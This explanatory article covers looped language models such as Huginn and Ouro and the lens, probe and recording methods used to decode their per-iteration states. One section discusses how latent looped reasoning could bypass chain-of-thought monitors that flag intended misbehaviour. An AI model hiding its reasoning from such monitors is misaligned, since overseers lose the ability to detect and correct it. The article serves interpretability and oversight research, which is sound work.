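# Logit lens and coda lens: reading what looped language models compute at each iteration

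## Looped language models and the idea of reading their states

A looped language model runs its text through the same layers several times before producing the next word, whereas most language models use each layer once per word. This repetition gives a small network the computing depth of a much larger one. The output does not show the extra computation, whose intermediate results are long lists of numbers. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to turn those numbers back into words or labels at each pass to learn what the repeated layers compute.

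### Tokens, states and scores

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table maps each token to a vector, and from then on the model holds one vector for each position in the text. The vector at a position after a given layer is that position's *state*, also called its hidden state or activation.

The layers are transformer *blocks*, each with two parts. Attention mixes information from earlier positions into a position's vector, which is how the state at the end of "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" comes to reflect the digits before it. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. In the textbook design neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

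$$\hat{x} = x + \text{Attn}(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad x' = \hat{x} + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(\hat{x}))$$

MLP is the feed-forward network, and norm is the *normalisation* step, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*.

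After the last block, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which gives one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Every block adds to the same running sum that the unembedding matrix finally decodes, so much of the work on reading states starts from the hope that a state from halfway through the blocks already decodes to recognisable tokens.

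Huginn and Ouro, the two looped models described below, only roughly fit the description of blocks adding to a stream. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that both models also normalise the running sum itself. Every block therefore rescales what earlier blocks added.

### Repeating the blocks

The idea is older than today's large models. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, count the Universal Transformer and ALBERT, from 2019 and 2020, among the early examples. They write a basic looped model as three functions:

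$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_{r+1} = F(h_r), \qquad \hat{y} = G(h_R)$$

$P$ prepares the first state, $F$ updates it $R$ times with the same weights, and $G$ turns the last state into a prediction. The blocks in $P$ are called the *prelude*, those in $F$ are the *core*, and those in $G$ are the *coda*. A model may lack a prelude or a coda. One pass through the core is an *iteration*, which papers also call a recurrence, loop or recurrent step. Since each core layer runs many times, a name like "layer 3" can be ambiguous, so researchers count *virtual layers*, one for each execution of a block.

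In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn-3.5B with all three parts. Two prelude blocks encode the prompt as a set of vectors $e$. The loop starts from random noise $s_0$, and each iteration computes $s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$, where $R$ now stands for the four core blocks. At the entrance to the core, a learned matrix maps the concatenated current state and encoded prompt back to the width of a single state. Feeding in the prompt at every iteration is called *input injection*. After the last iteration, two coda blocks and the unembedding matrix produce the probabilities. With 32 iterations, the eight distinct blocks unfold into 132 virtual layers.

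The noise and the injection are both meant to make the loop settle on a state that depends on the prompt and not on where the loop began. Blayney and colleagues tested injection on randomly initialised 12-block models. Most versions settled on a *fixed point*, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged, but only with injection. The version with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps stayed unstable even with injection.

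During training, Geiping and colleagues randomly sampled the number of iterations for each input sequence, usually modest but occasionally very large. They computed the loss only on the final iteration's output and sent gradients back through only the last eight iterations. Intermediate states had no prediction target, but the coda still learned to decode states from many points in the loop, because an intermediate state in a long run would be the final state in a shorter one.

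Ouro, introduced by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, has a simpler design. It runs an ordinary stack of blocks four times, with no prelude or coda. Token embeddings enter only at the start of the first iteration, and each iteration's output is the entire input to the next. The team began training with eight iterations but cut the number to four after running into loss spikes.

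The larger difference is in the loss. Ouro's output head makes a next-token prediction after every iteration, and training improves all of these predictions together, a practice known as *deep supervision*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\, \mathcal{L}^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{(t)}$ is the prediction loss after iteration $t$. The weight $p(t \mid x)$ comes from an exit gate, a small learned component that estimates how likely the model should be to stop at that iteration. $H$ is the entropy of those weights, and $\beta$ sets how much the entropy counts. Without the entropy term, later iterations would attract more weight because they predict better, and the added weight would give them more training, until only the last one mattered. Zhu and colleagues added the term to keep some weight on the early iterations, which also keeps some pressure on their states to be decodable.

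| | Huginn-3.5B | Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 1.4 or 2.6 billion |
| Blocks (prelude, core, coda) | 2, 4, 2 | 0, 24 or 48, 0 |
| Numbers in one state | 5,280 | 2,048 |
| Training text | 800 billion tokens | 7.7 trillion tokens |
| Loop starts from | random noise | token embeddings |
| Input injection | yes | no |
| Iterations in training | random | 8, later 4 |
| Loss on the output of | the last iteration | every iteration |

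Researchers also study Parcae, a smaller looped model with input injection, and retrofitted versions of Llama and OLMo, made by turning some of the blocks in these ordinary pretrained transformers into a loop.

### Hidden steps or one guess, refined

Extra iterations help. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Huginn solves none with one iteration and about 35% with 32 when allowed to write out its reasoning in both cases. The smaller Ouro model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rises from 41% after one iteration to 60% after two, 67% after three and just over 67% after four, then falls to 64% after eight.

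Two different processes could produce such gains. Take the sum 2 * 3 + 1. An early iteration might compute the 6, and a later one might use it to get 7. This would be a *latent chain of thought*, in which the model works out intermediate results in sequence inside its states without writing them down. Alternatively, the first iteration might weakly favour some digits over others, and later iterations might increasingly favour 7 without the model computing the 6 as a separate step. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated which account fits Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. They reasoned that if the model used hidden steps, the 6 should rise in the decoded rankings before the 7, and they found little sign of this.

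*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that looped models can, in theory, simulate chain-of-thought reasoning, generating "latent thoughts" at each iteration. Its construction reproduces $m$ written steps in $m$ iterations, but Le and colleagues point out that it also uses $m$ extra token positions, a wider state and more attention heads. The simulation therefore can't be credited to the loop alone, and the construction doesn't show what looped models learn in training.

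Small trained models offer more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues gave transformers nested arithmetic problems, modulo 23, without letting them write out intermediate steps. On the longest problems, of length 24, two blocks looped six times reached 78% accuracy. Twelve separate blocks, which use the same amount of computation, reached 35%, and the two blocks run once reached 7.5%. In a separate test, looping didn't increase how much factual knowledge the models stored, which stayed at about two bits per parameter. So looping seems to help a model combine things it already knows, as one would expect if the loop carried out steps. However, accuracy scores don't show what the states contained at each iteration.

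Even real steps wouldn't have to follow the order in which a person would write them. Zhu and colleagues also proved that an idealised one-layer looped network can decide whether one point in a graph is reachable from another in a number of iterations that grows only with the logarithm of the length of the graph's longest shortest path. The network joins many short paths in parallel, whereas a person would trace one link at a time. The proof assumes full attention and a simplified threshold operation, so trained models may not work this way. It is still a reason to be careful with any test that requires 6 to appear first and 7 second.

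Deep supervision trained every Ouro iteration to predict the next token, which is 7 in the example. The loss doesn't reward making the intermediate result, 6, decodable, so the state could hold it in a form that the output head doesn't decode. The training therefore supports a narrower claim than that of Zhu and colleagues, who call the text decoded from each iteration "a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents".

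### What is at stake for monitoring

Developers rely on written reasoning to supervise their models. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe how an automated monitor reads the chain of thought a model writes before it acts and flags signs that it intends to misbehave. Their case for monitoring rests partly on the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, information moves upward through a fixed number of blocks and can return from a late block to an early one only through a token the model has just written. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, though they acknowledge that the text can still leave out incriminating reasoning.

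In a looped model, the state at the end of the core returns to its beginning without first being turned into a token. Korbak and colleagues cite Huginn's design as one that might lose the safety advantage of reasoning in text. How much is lost depends on what the iterations do. If they carry out reasoning steps, reasoning that once needed text can happen without appearing there. If they mostly refine a guess, models will still need text for hard problems, and monitors will be able to read it.

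The question arose for commercial models in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, described a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. Three months later, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

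OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives the worry some support. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. Lower perplexity, which means better next-token prediction, has the same effect, so ordinary progress pushes in this direction too. OpenAI's researchers expect chains of thought to become a weaker basis for monitoring as models grow more capable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants to track the risk through "opaque serial depth", a proxy from Google DeepMind researchers for how much serial thinking a model can do without verbalising it. It describes what an architecture permits, so finding out whether a trained model uses that capacity requires looking at the model's states.

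### Ways of reading a state

In each method, the researcher runs a prompt through the model, records the states, and applies a decoder to them. The model's weights stay frozen, so the decoder cannot change the computation it is supposed to describe. The methods differ in where the decoder comes from.

*Fixed readouts* reuse parts of the model and need no training. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state, as though the model had stopped there. The coda lens passes the state through the coda first, so it works on Huginn but not on Ouro, which has no coda. If a lens produces a number, the model's own output layers can extract that number from the state. Nonsense is harder to interpret, because those layers were trained to decode states from the end of the computation and may fail on a state that holds the same information in another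 form.

*Fitted readouts* are meant to correct for that difference in form. The tuned lens adds a linear map and an offset before the unembedding matrix for each layer, and trains them to make the decoded distribution match the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens instead computes its map from the model, as the average derivative of a later state with respect to the state being read. This derivative measures how a small change in the state being read affects the later one. Both methods need sample text but no labels. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, it is biased toward the final answer and may miss an intermediate one.

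To build a *linear probe*, a researcher chooses a value, such as the result of the first operation in a sum, labels many examples with that value, and trains a linear classifier to predict it from the states. The probe can detect quantities that no single token expresses, and it can find a 6 that both fixed lenses miss. It can also detect information that the model never uses. To learn whether the 7 depends on that 6, the researcher has to change the state partway through the computation and check whether the answer changes.

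## Recording a state from every iteration

All of these readouts need recorded states, which are awkward to collect from a looped model because each core block produces a new state at every iteration. Researchers therefore *unroll* the loop, treating the model as one long stack of virtual layers, some of which share the same weights.

### Numbering the virtual layers

Lu and colleagues write the unrolled Huginn as a single sequence of states. In slightly condensed form, for $r$ iterations:

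$$s_i = \begin{cases} \text{token embeddings} & i = 0 \\ P_i(s_{i-1}) & i = 1, 2 \\ R_1(s_2, n) & i = 3 \\ R_1(s_2, s_{i-1}) & i = 7, 11, \dots, 4r-1 \\ R_{((i-3) \bmod 4)+1}(s_{i-1}) & \text{all other } i \text{ up to } 2+4r \\ C_{i-(2+4r)}(s_{i-1}) & i = 3+4r,\; 4+4r \end{cases}$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the prelude blocks, $R_1$ to $R_4$ the core blocks, $C_1$ and $C_2$ the coda blocks, and $n$ is the starting noise. Input injection gives $R_1$ a second input, the encoded prompt $s_2$. The other blocks take only the preceding state as input. Lu and colleagues ran 16 iterations, for a total of 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 block executions, 64 of which are of the four core blocks.

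Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, number the blocks from zero and leave the embeddings out. Their rule for Huginn's core is

$$v = 2 + 4k + i$$

where $k$ is the number of iterations already completed and $i$ is the block's place in the core, also counted from zero. The third core block in the seventh iteration has $k = 6$ and $i = 2$, so it is virtual layer 2 + 4 × 6 + 2 = 28. In Lu and colleagues' numbering the same state is $s_{29}$.

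| Huginn at 16 iterations | Lu and colleagues | Wang and Reid |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | $s_0$ | not numbered |
| Prelude | $s_1$–$s_2$ | 0–1 |
| Core, iteration 1 | $s_3$–$s_6$ | 2–5 |
| Core, iteration 7 | $s_{27}$–$s_{30}$ | 26–29 |
| Core, iteration 16 | $s_{63}$–$s_{66}$ | 62–65 |
| Coda | $s_{67}$–$s_{68}$ | 66–67 |

The coda's virtual layer numbers depend on the number of iterations. With 32 iterations, virtual layer 66 is the first core block of iteration 17, and the coda moves to layers 130 and 131.

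Ouro repeats its whole stack, so the virtual layer is just $v = 48k + \text{layer}$. The four iterations of the 2.6-billion-parameter model end at virtual layers 47, 95, 143 and 191. For the smaller model, replace 48 with 24 in the formula.

Recording a state one block away from the end of an iteration can change the result a great deal. When Wang and Reid decoded Ouro's states directly with its output head, the state at virtual layer 190, one block before the end, gave the model's final top token 71% of the time. At the ends of the first three iterations, with at least 48 blocks still to run, agreement was as high as 92%. Training made the states at those exact points decodable, and the states next to them can be much less so.

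An index also doesn't specify whether the recorder takes the state before or after normalisation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) records the state at the end of each Ouro iteration, after the final normalisation, because the next iteration receives that vector. A recorder attached only to the last block would capture the vector before normalisation.

### Choosing what to record

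Huginn produces about 359,000 numbers per token over 16 iterations, and the larger Ouro produces about 393,000 over four. Lu and colleagues kept the output of every block for short arithmetic questions. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight looped models and kept only the state at the end of each iteration. Every iteration ends at the same place in the network as the final one, so they could decode each state through the model's own output path. These recordings don't show what happens within an iteration. Kirin reads three of Ouro's 48 blocks in all four iterations and joins the results into one vector of 24,576 numbers.

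A researcher who records the state after several blocks in each iteration also has to decide how to group the measurements. Blayney and colleagues plot the same measurements both by iteration, to follow the state through the blocks of one iteration, and by block, to follow one block's output from each iteration to the next. Tracing a value across Huginn's iterations requires the plot by block, because the outputs of its four core blocks decode so differently that a line through all of them rises and falls within every iteration, whatever the model is computing.

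#### Token positions

Most studies of arithmetic read the state at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from it. Ouro gives each digit its own token, so for a two-digit answer it is also natural to read the state at the tens digit, from which the model predicts the units digit. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) reads this state after supplying the correct tens digit.

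Merin also shows that probe results can depend heavily on which token is probed. In the smaller Ouro model, a linear probe identified a digit from the question perfectly at the digit's own token, but did no better than chance three or more tokens later. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed that a trace of it still reached the last token. Failing to read a value at the end of the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the value may be clearer at another position or present in a form the probe can't detect.

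Some researchers average the states over all positions, as Kirin does and as Blayney and colleagues do for their probes. Averaging suits questions about the whole text, such as whether an answer will be correct. It works less well for finding the intermediate result 6 in 2 * 3 + 1, because the average doesn't show which token's state held it.

#### Prompt tokens and answer tokens

Olszowiec and colleagues had each model generate an answer, then recorded a single pass over the prompt and answer together and analysed the two parts separately. For prompt tokens, the true next token is known, so they could measure how accurately each iteration predicts the text. For answer tokens, they could only compare each iteration's prediction with the token the model went on to write. Agreement shows how early the prediction settled on that token, which may still be wrong.

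States recorded from generated text can also reflect an answer the model has already written. Kirin tested whether Ouro's states could predict if its answer to a logic question would be correct, at first using states from all the text before the line marked as the final answer. An audit of 1,557 answers found that 56% had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been detecting a conclusion already in the text instead of predicting one. Kirin then restricted the test to the first 48 generated tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

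Studies of hidden steps go further and prompt the model to answer without writing any steps. If Huginn can write out its working for 2 * 3 + 1, a 6 decoded from its state may just be the next token it is about to write. Lu and colleagues used a system message, "Always return only the final answer straightway", followed by four worked examples containing only questions and answers. Merin placed four GSM8K problems before the test question, each followed directly by its final number.

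Both models do badly under these conditions. Huginn got 19% of Lu and colleagues' one-digit problems right, and the smaller Ouro scored 23% on GSM8K after four iterations. If researchers include wrong answers, they may fail to find an intermediate value because the model never computed it correctly. Lu and colleagues therefore searched for hidden steps only in questions the model answered correctly.

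#### The number of iterations

Geiping and colleagues tried giving Huginn's core the iteration number as an input, but dropped the idea because the resulting models couldn't run for longer than they had in training. Without that input, a 32-iteration run over a fixed text goes through the same core states as a 16-iteration run from the same starting noise, and then continues. The length of the run determines which prediction counts as final.

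Lu and colleagues, Wang and Reid, and Olszowiec and colleagues stopped Huginn at 16 iterations, half its training average. Luo and Yu (2026) used 32 in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. The model's download page, tomg-group-umd's *Huginn-0125*, describes answers from fewer than four iterations as very coarse and reports no further improvement beyond about 64.

Ouro tolerates extra iterations less well. Olszowiec and colleagues ran it for six iterations, two more than its final training depth, and the smaller model's accuracy on prompt tokens fell from 0.605 to 0.580. Blayney and colleagues ran 128 iterations and found that Ouro's states kept drifting while Huginn's settled. A reading from Ouro's sixth iteration comes from a model running outside its training conditions, so it shouldn't count as evidence about the model's normal computation.

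#### Precision and question format

Researchers often run these models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Luo and Yu found that this changed a result when they measured how far the scores of competing answers rose and fell together during the late iterations of a retrofitted Llama. In BF16, the shared movement was 9.6 percentage points below what a shuffled comparison predicted. In the 32-bit format FP32, the gap shrank to 1.2 points, and its confidence interval included zero. Rounding probably matters most in late iterations, where updates are often tiny. Merin ran Ouro in FP32, whereas Huginn's developers recommend BF16 because they trained the model in it. It seems safest to repeat late-iteration results in both formats.

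The format of the question matters too. Luo and Yu had Huginn choose between labelled options, then scored the full text of each answer without showing the options. The two formats led to the same final answer on only 10 of 32 questions from ARC, a science test, so recording every iteration under each format would often trace the model's path to different answers.

### Faults that raise no error

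The usual recording tool is a *hook*, a function that the software library PyTorch calls each time a block has computed its output. If the hook returns a value, PyTorch replaces the block's output with that value, so a hook meant only for recording should return nothing.

On an ordinary transformer, a hook can save each block's output under the block's name. On a looped model, the hook on a core block fires at every iteration, and each new state overwrites the one before. After 16 iterations of Huginn, the recorder holds only eight states, one per physical block, and the four from the core all come from iteration 16. Wang and Reid's adapter avoids this by replacing the model's list of blocks with stand-ins, one for each virtual layer. Each stand-in's hook fires only when that virtual layer runs.

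They describe three further faults that can corrupt results without an error message. One comes from Huginn's starting state, which is random noise drawn anew on every run, so two recordings of the same prompt differ. Different starts tend to converge, so the problem should be largest in early iterations, where a hidden intermediate step might first appear. The noise also makes comparisons between prompts unreliable, since it may account for part of the difference between two states. Wang and Reid set the random-number generator to the same seed before each run and switched off the optional noise that Huginn can add at test time.

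The next fault affects only methods that need gradients, such as the Jacobian lens. Huginn's code divides the iterations into a phase that doesn't track gradients and a phase that does. If the user gives the number of iterations as a single number, all of them run in the untracked phase, and every derivative through the loop is exactly zero. The states are still correct, but a researcher could easily mistake the zeros for evidence that early iterations don't influence later ones. The standard example on tomg-group-umd's page uses a single number, `num_steps=32`, so anyone who copies it and then computes gradients will have this problem. Passing the pair `(0, r)` fixes it by requesting no untracked iterations and $r$ tracked ones.

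Gradient checkpointing causes the remaining fault. To save memory, it discards intermediate results during the forward pass and, in the words of PyTorch's documentation, "recomputes them during the backward pass". This runs the blocks again, so their hooks fire again. A recorder that identifies virtual layers by counting executions also counts these repeated executions, so it can assign states to the wrong iteration. Wang and Reid advise leaving checkpointing off.

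Huginn's developers warn of a related problem with the key-value cache, which stores attention data from earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute it for each new one. Huginn needs a separate cache entry for each execution of a core block. Without its custom cache, later iterations overwrite the entries of earlier ones. The developers caution that updates to the surrounding software may break the code that installs this cache. Overwriting entries is worse than recording a state incorrectly because it changes the model's computation. Wang and Reid avoided the problem by running every pass without a cache. Olszowiec and colleagues kept the caches, but the design of some meant they had to run prompts one at a time.

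### Checks before reading anything

Wang and Reid test their adapter before they interpret any state. They check that each physical block gives a different output each time it runs, which catches a hook that overwrites its earlier recordings. This check works best on early iterations, because Huginn's late states barely change from one pass to the next. They also run the same input twice and require the results to match bit for bit. This test fails if the starting noise is unseeded. For gradient methods, they also require a non-zero derivative at every iteration.

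Finally, they decode the last recorded state and compare the result with the model's own logits, which should match exactly. Merin similarly compared a custom forward pass for Ouro with the model's own and found a maximum logit difference of 0. A match rules out a missing or doubled output normalisation and a wrong final index, but it doesn't rule out mislabelled earlier states. An overwriting hook would pass this test because the one state it keeps from each block is the one that leads to the final prediction. It would also pass the repeat-run test because it overwrites the same states each time, so the comparison between executions is the one essential check.

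## The logit lens: decoding a state with the output matrix

The simplest way to read a recorded state is to treat it as if it were the last one. The logit lens sends a state $s$ from any virtual layer straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W$:

$$p = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(s)\,W)$$

$W$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of that column with the normalised state. A token gets a high logit when the state points in roughly the same direction as the token's column. On Huginn, Norm is RMSNorm. Parcae has a learned linear map between its core and its coda, so Blayney and colleagues first apply that map to any state from before the coda.

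### Why a half-finished state might decode

The case for the lens rests on how blocks update the state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it out for an ordinary transformer. If block $k$ adds an update $F_k(s_k)$, the final logits depend on any earlier state $s_\ell$ as follows:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big(s_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(s_k)\Big)\, W$$

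The logit lens leaves out the sum of the remaining updates, so its reading matches the final output if those updates are zero and comes close if they are small. It does not predict what the later blocks will do. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers it to a trained lens for that reason, since the study is about how close each state already is to one from which the answer can be read directly.

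The deletion makes sense only if early and late states share a format. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), gives two reasons to expect this. Each block adds to its input, so it can easily learn to leave the vector unchanged, and the format tends to stay the same unless training favours a change. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees a shared format, because a network could rotate its state at every block, compensate in the next block's weights, and produce exactly the same text.

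The argument is weaker in places for looped models. Ouro's blocks add to a running sum within an iteration, and the model normalises that sum only when the iteration ends. Huginn normalises its state twice in every block, and input injection alters it again at the start of each iteration. Even if every remaining attention and feed-forward update were zero, Huginn's state would still go through those steps, which the lens skips. nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-2 kept tokens in a second, hidden format, because each layer would have to learn the translation separately. But a looped core shares its weights across iterations, so it could learn the translation once and use it at every iteration.

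### A rotation that hides a token

A model with two numbers per state and three tokens shows how the lens can go wrong. Tokens A, B and C have the output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the state is (3, 4). Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$, so with all the learned weights at 1, RMSNorm turns it into (0.85, 1.13), and B has the largest dot product. Rotating the original state a quarter-circle clockwise gives (4, −3), and A then has the largest dot product.

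| State | Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.85, 1.13, −1.98 | 42%, 56%, 2% |
| (4, −3) | 1.13, −0.85, −0.28 | 72%, 10%, 18% |

B has dropped from first place to last. The rotation preserves all the information, because reversing it recovers (3, 4) exactly, and a later block with suitably rotated weights could use the vector as before. The wrong reading is also more confident than the correct one, so high confidence doesn't show that a reading is correct. A learned linear map could undo the rotation, but the logit lens doesn't include one.

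Something close to this happens in real models. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) applied the lens to language models that also process media such as sound and video. In three of them, the lens showed almost no signal of the correct answer at any layer, but linear probes on the same models detected misleading inputs with 83% to 99% accuracy. The study concludes that the information lay in directions the unembedding matrix doesn't decode.

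It found the reverse in several other models, including Qwen2.5-Omni. In these models, the lens decoded the correct answer from the middle layers, but the answer faded before the output. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranking. A high score shows that the state aligns with a token's output vector, but not that later blocks use that alignment. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of small looped models, changes the states to test whether later blocks use it.

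### What the usual measures hide

The lens returns tens of thousands of probabilities for every state, so studies summarize each reading with a single number. Four such measures are common, and they can make the same states look quite different.

*Token rank* is a token's position when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable. It can track a token that is still far from first place, such as the intermediate result 6 in 2 * 3 + 1. A reading with no information would put that token about halfway down the list. Rank doesn't measure confidence, since a token in first place may have a probability of 90% or 3%. A single extreme value can also distort an average rank. If a token ranks first on 99 questions and 30,000th on one, the average is 301.

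*Top-1 agreement* is the share of positions where the lens's top token matches the model's final top token, or the token it went on to write. A token ranked second counts the same as one ranked last, and a sensible reading counts as a miss if it isn't the next word. Wang and Reid told models to think of a sport and describe the atmosphere at a big match without naming the sport. Midway through Ouro's third iteration, while the model was still restating the task, the lens's top five tokens were "Football", "football", "championship", "stadium" and "sports", each with a probability of 3% or less. This would count as agreement only if the next word were "Football".

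The *probability of the emitted token* does reflect confidence, but it doesn't show how probable the other tokens are. A value of 3% could belong to the top token in a flat distribution or to a token far less likely than the top one. An average of 50% could come from a lens that assigns the emitted token about 50% at every position, or from one that assigns it nearly 100% at half the positions and nearly 0% at the rest.

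*KL divergence* compares the model's whole final distribution $p$ with the decoded distribution $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical distributions score 0. Exponentiating the result gives the geometric average, weighted by $p$, of the ratio of the model's final probabilities to the decoded ones. This ratio is about 1.1 at 0.1 nats and about 5.5 at 1.7 nats. Whether the two distributions rank the tokens differently or only differ in confidence can't be determined from this number alone. It also isn't a distance, because swapping the two distributions can change it. In the toy model, it is 0.68 nats with (3, 4) as the final state and (4, −3) as the intermediate one, but 0.57 nats with the states swapped. After readers pointed out this asymmetry, nostalgebraist withdrew a description of GPT-2's predictions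 as jumping away from the input and then moving smoothly to the output.

Averaging over questions can also hide what happens in a looped model. *Beyond the Training Horizon* distinguishes the peak of an average from the average of the peaks. Suppose the lens gives an intermediate result a probability of 0.9 at iteration 2 on one question and at iteration 5 on another, and close to 0 at all other iterations. The average over the two questions peaks at about 0.45, while the average of their separate peaks is 0.9. If harder questions take more iterations, averaging over questions first will make clear intermediate results look weak because they appear at different iterations.

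All but the first of these measures compare the decoded state with the final output. They are suitable for testing whether the output head can decode a state at all, but not for finding hidden steps. If Huginn's state decoded to 6 with complete certainty before the model answered 7, the reading would score about as badly as possible on agreement, emitted-token probability and KL divergence. Finding that step requires tracking the token 6 itself.

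### From GPT-2 to the models where the lens failed

In the original post, nostalgebraist decoded states from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each state, as the model processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right general kind, and then better guesses, which were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. For example, when the text broke off at "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the final prediction, "oregressive". nostalgebraist compared this pattern to the Universal Transformer's idea of repeatedly refining a guess. The first logit-lens readings therefore suggested refinement rather than hidden steps, although GPT-2 has no loop. The lens is somewhat biased toward this interpretation because it can express a state only as a list of candidate tokens.

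One example in the post doesn't show gradual refinement. A passage used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the decoded predictions until the very last layers. The model must have held enough information to copy a rare word, but in most layers that information was not in the form of a prediction.

The logit lens doesn't work well on every model. According to Belrose and colleagues, nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo family, and tried to fix this by keeping the model's last block as part of the decoder. Even with that change, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 in their example. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the most recent input token. In arithmetic problems, a digit repeated from the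 question can therefore look like a computed result.

They also measured how far the lens favours some tokens over others across a large body of text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits (roughly 3 nats) at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by 0.0068 bits.

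Their explanation starts from the sum of later updates that the lens leaves out. If those updates don't average to zero, leaving them out also removes a constant offset that the network depends on. A few entries of the state can also take extreme values in some layers but not others, and the statistics of the states gradually change with depth. The distortion is worst in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top tokens in those layers mostly came from outside the thousand most frequent. According to the study, this is most likely because the rest of the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so even arbitrary picks would usually come from it.

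*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists this mismatch of formats as the method's critical limitation. For looped models, the practical question is where in the loop the mismatch is small enough to ignore.

### Ouro at its loop ends, Huginn throughout

Wang and Reid decoded the larger Ouro model at the end of each iteration on text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The KL divergence from the final output was 1.7 nats after the first iteration, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. The fourth iteration changed the top prediction for only about 8% of tokens.

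The exit gate, which doesn't use a lens, suggests similar timing. Its average exit probabilities over the four iterations were 3%, 14%, 34% and 49%. The agreement is reassuring, but the gate isn't fully independent evidence, because Ouro's training tied it to the losses of those same four predictions.

Two individual prompts illustrate these averages. When Wang and Reid asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was the top token after one iteration and stayed there. For 47 + 38, the state decoded to "eighty" from the end of the second iteration onward. This may be a partial result on the way to 85, the kind of hidden step researchers look for, but a rough first guess at the answer would look much the same, and this is only one sum.

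KL divergence, like top-1 agreement, shows that states become less readable just before the end of an iteration. One block before the end of the last iteration, it was 0.8 nats, eight times its value after the third iteration. The later state should have been easier to decode if each block simply moved a shared vector closer to the answer.

Wang and Reid also had three models write replies to eight chat prompts and compared each state's reading with the token the model wrote next. The third model, Qwen3.6-27B, is an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. They stored only the top eight tokens per state, so the probability figures are lower bounds.

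| States | Top token is the emitted token | Mean probability of the emitted token |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loop ends | 64–71% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Ouro, mid-loop | 1–7% | not given |
| Huginn, core | 15–25% | 0.02–0.045 |
| Huginn, coda | 63% | 0.47 |
| Qwen, middle layers | at most 9% | 0.003 at layer 36 |

Huginn's row for the core covers virtual layers 14 to 65, from the fourth iteration through the sixteenth. The figures barely change across these layers. The states there are more readable than those in the middle of either other model, but far less readable than those at the ends of Ouro's loops. The row omits the first three iterations, where a short calculation might well take place.

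The two columns also show how much the choice of measure matters. The lens ranks the correct next token first about a fifth of the time, but the mean probability it gives that token is only about 0.03. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that, even at the positions where the correct token ranked first, its average probability can have been no more than about 15%, so Huginn's core states favor the next token only weakly.

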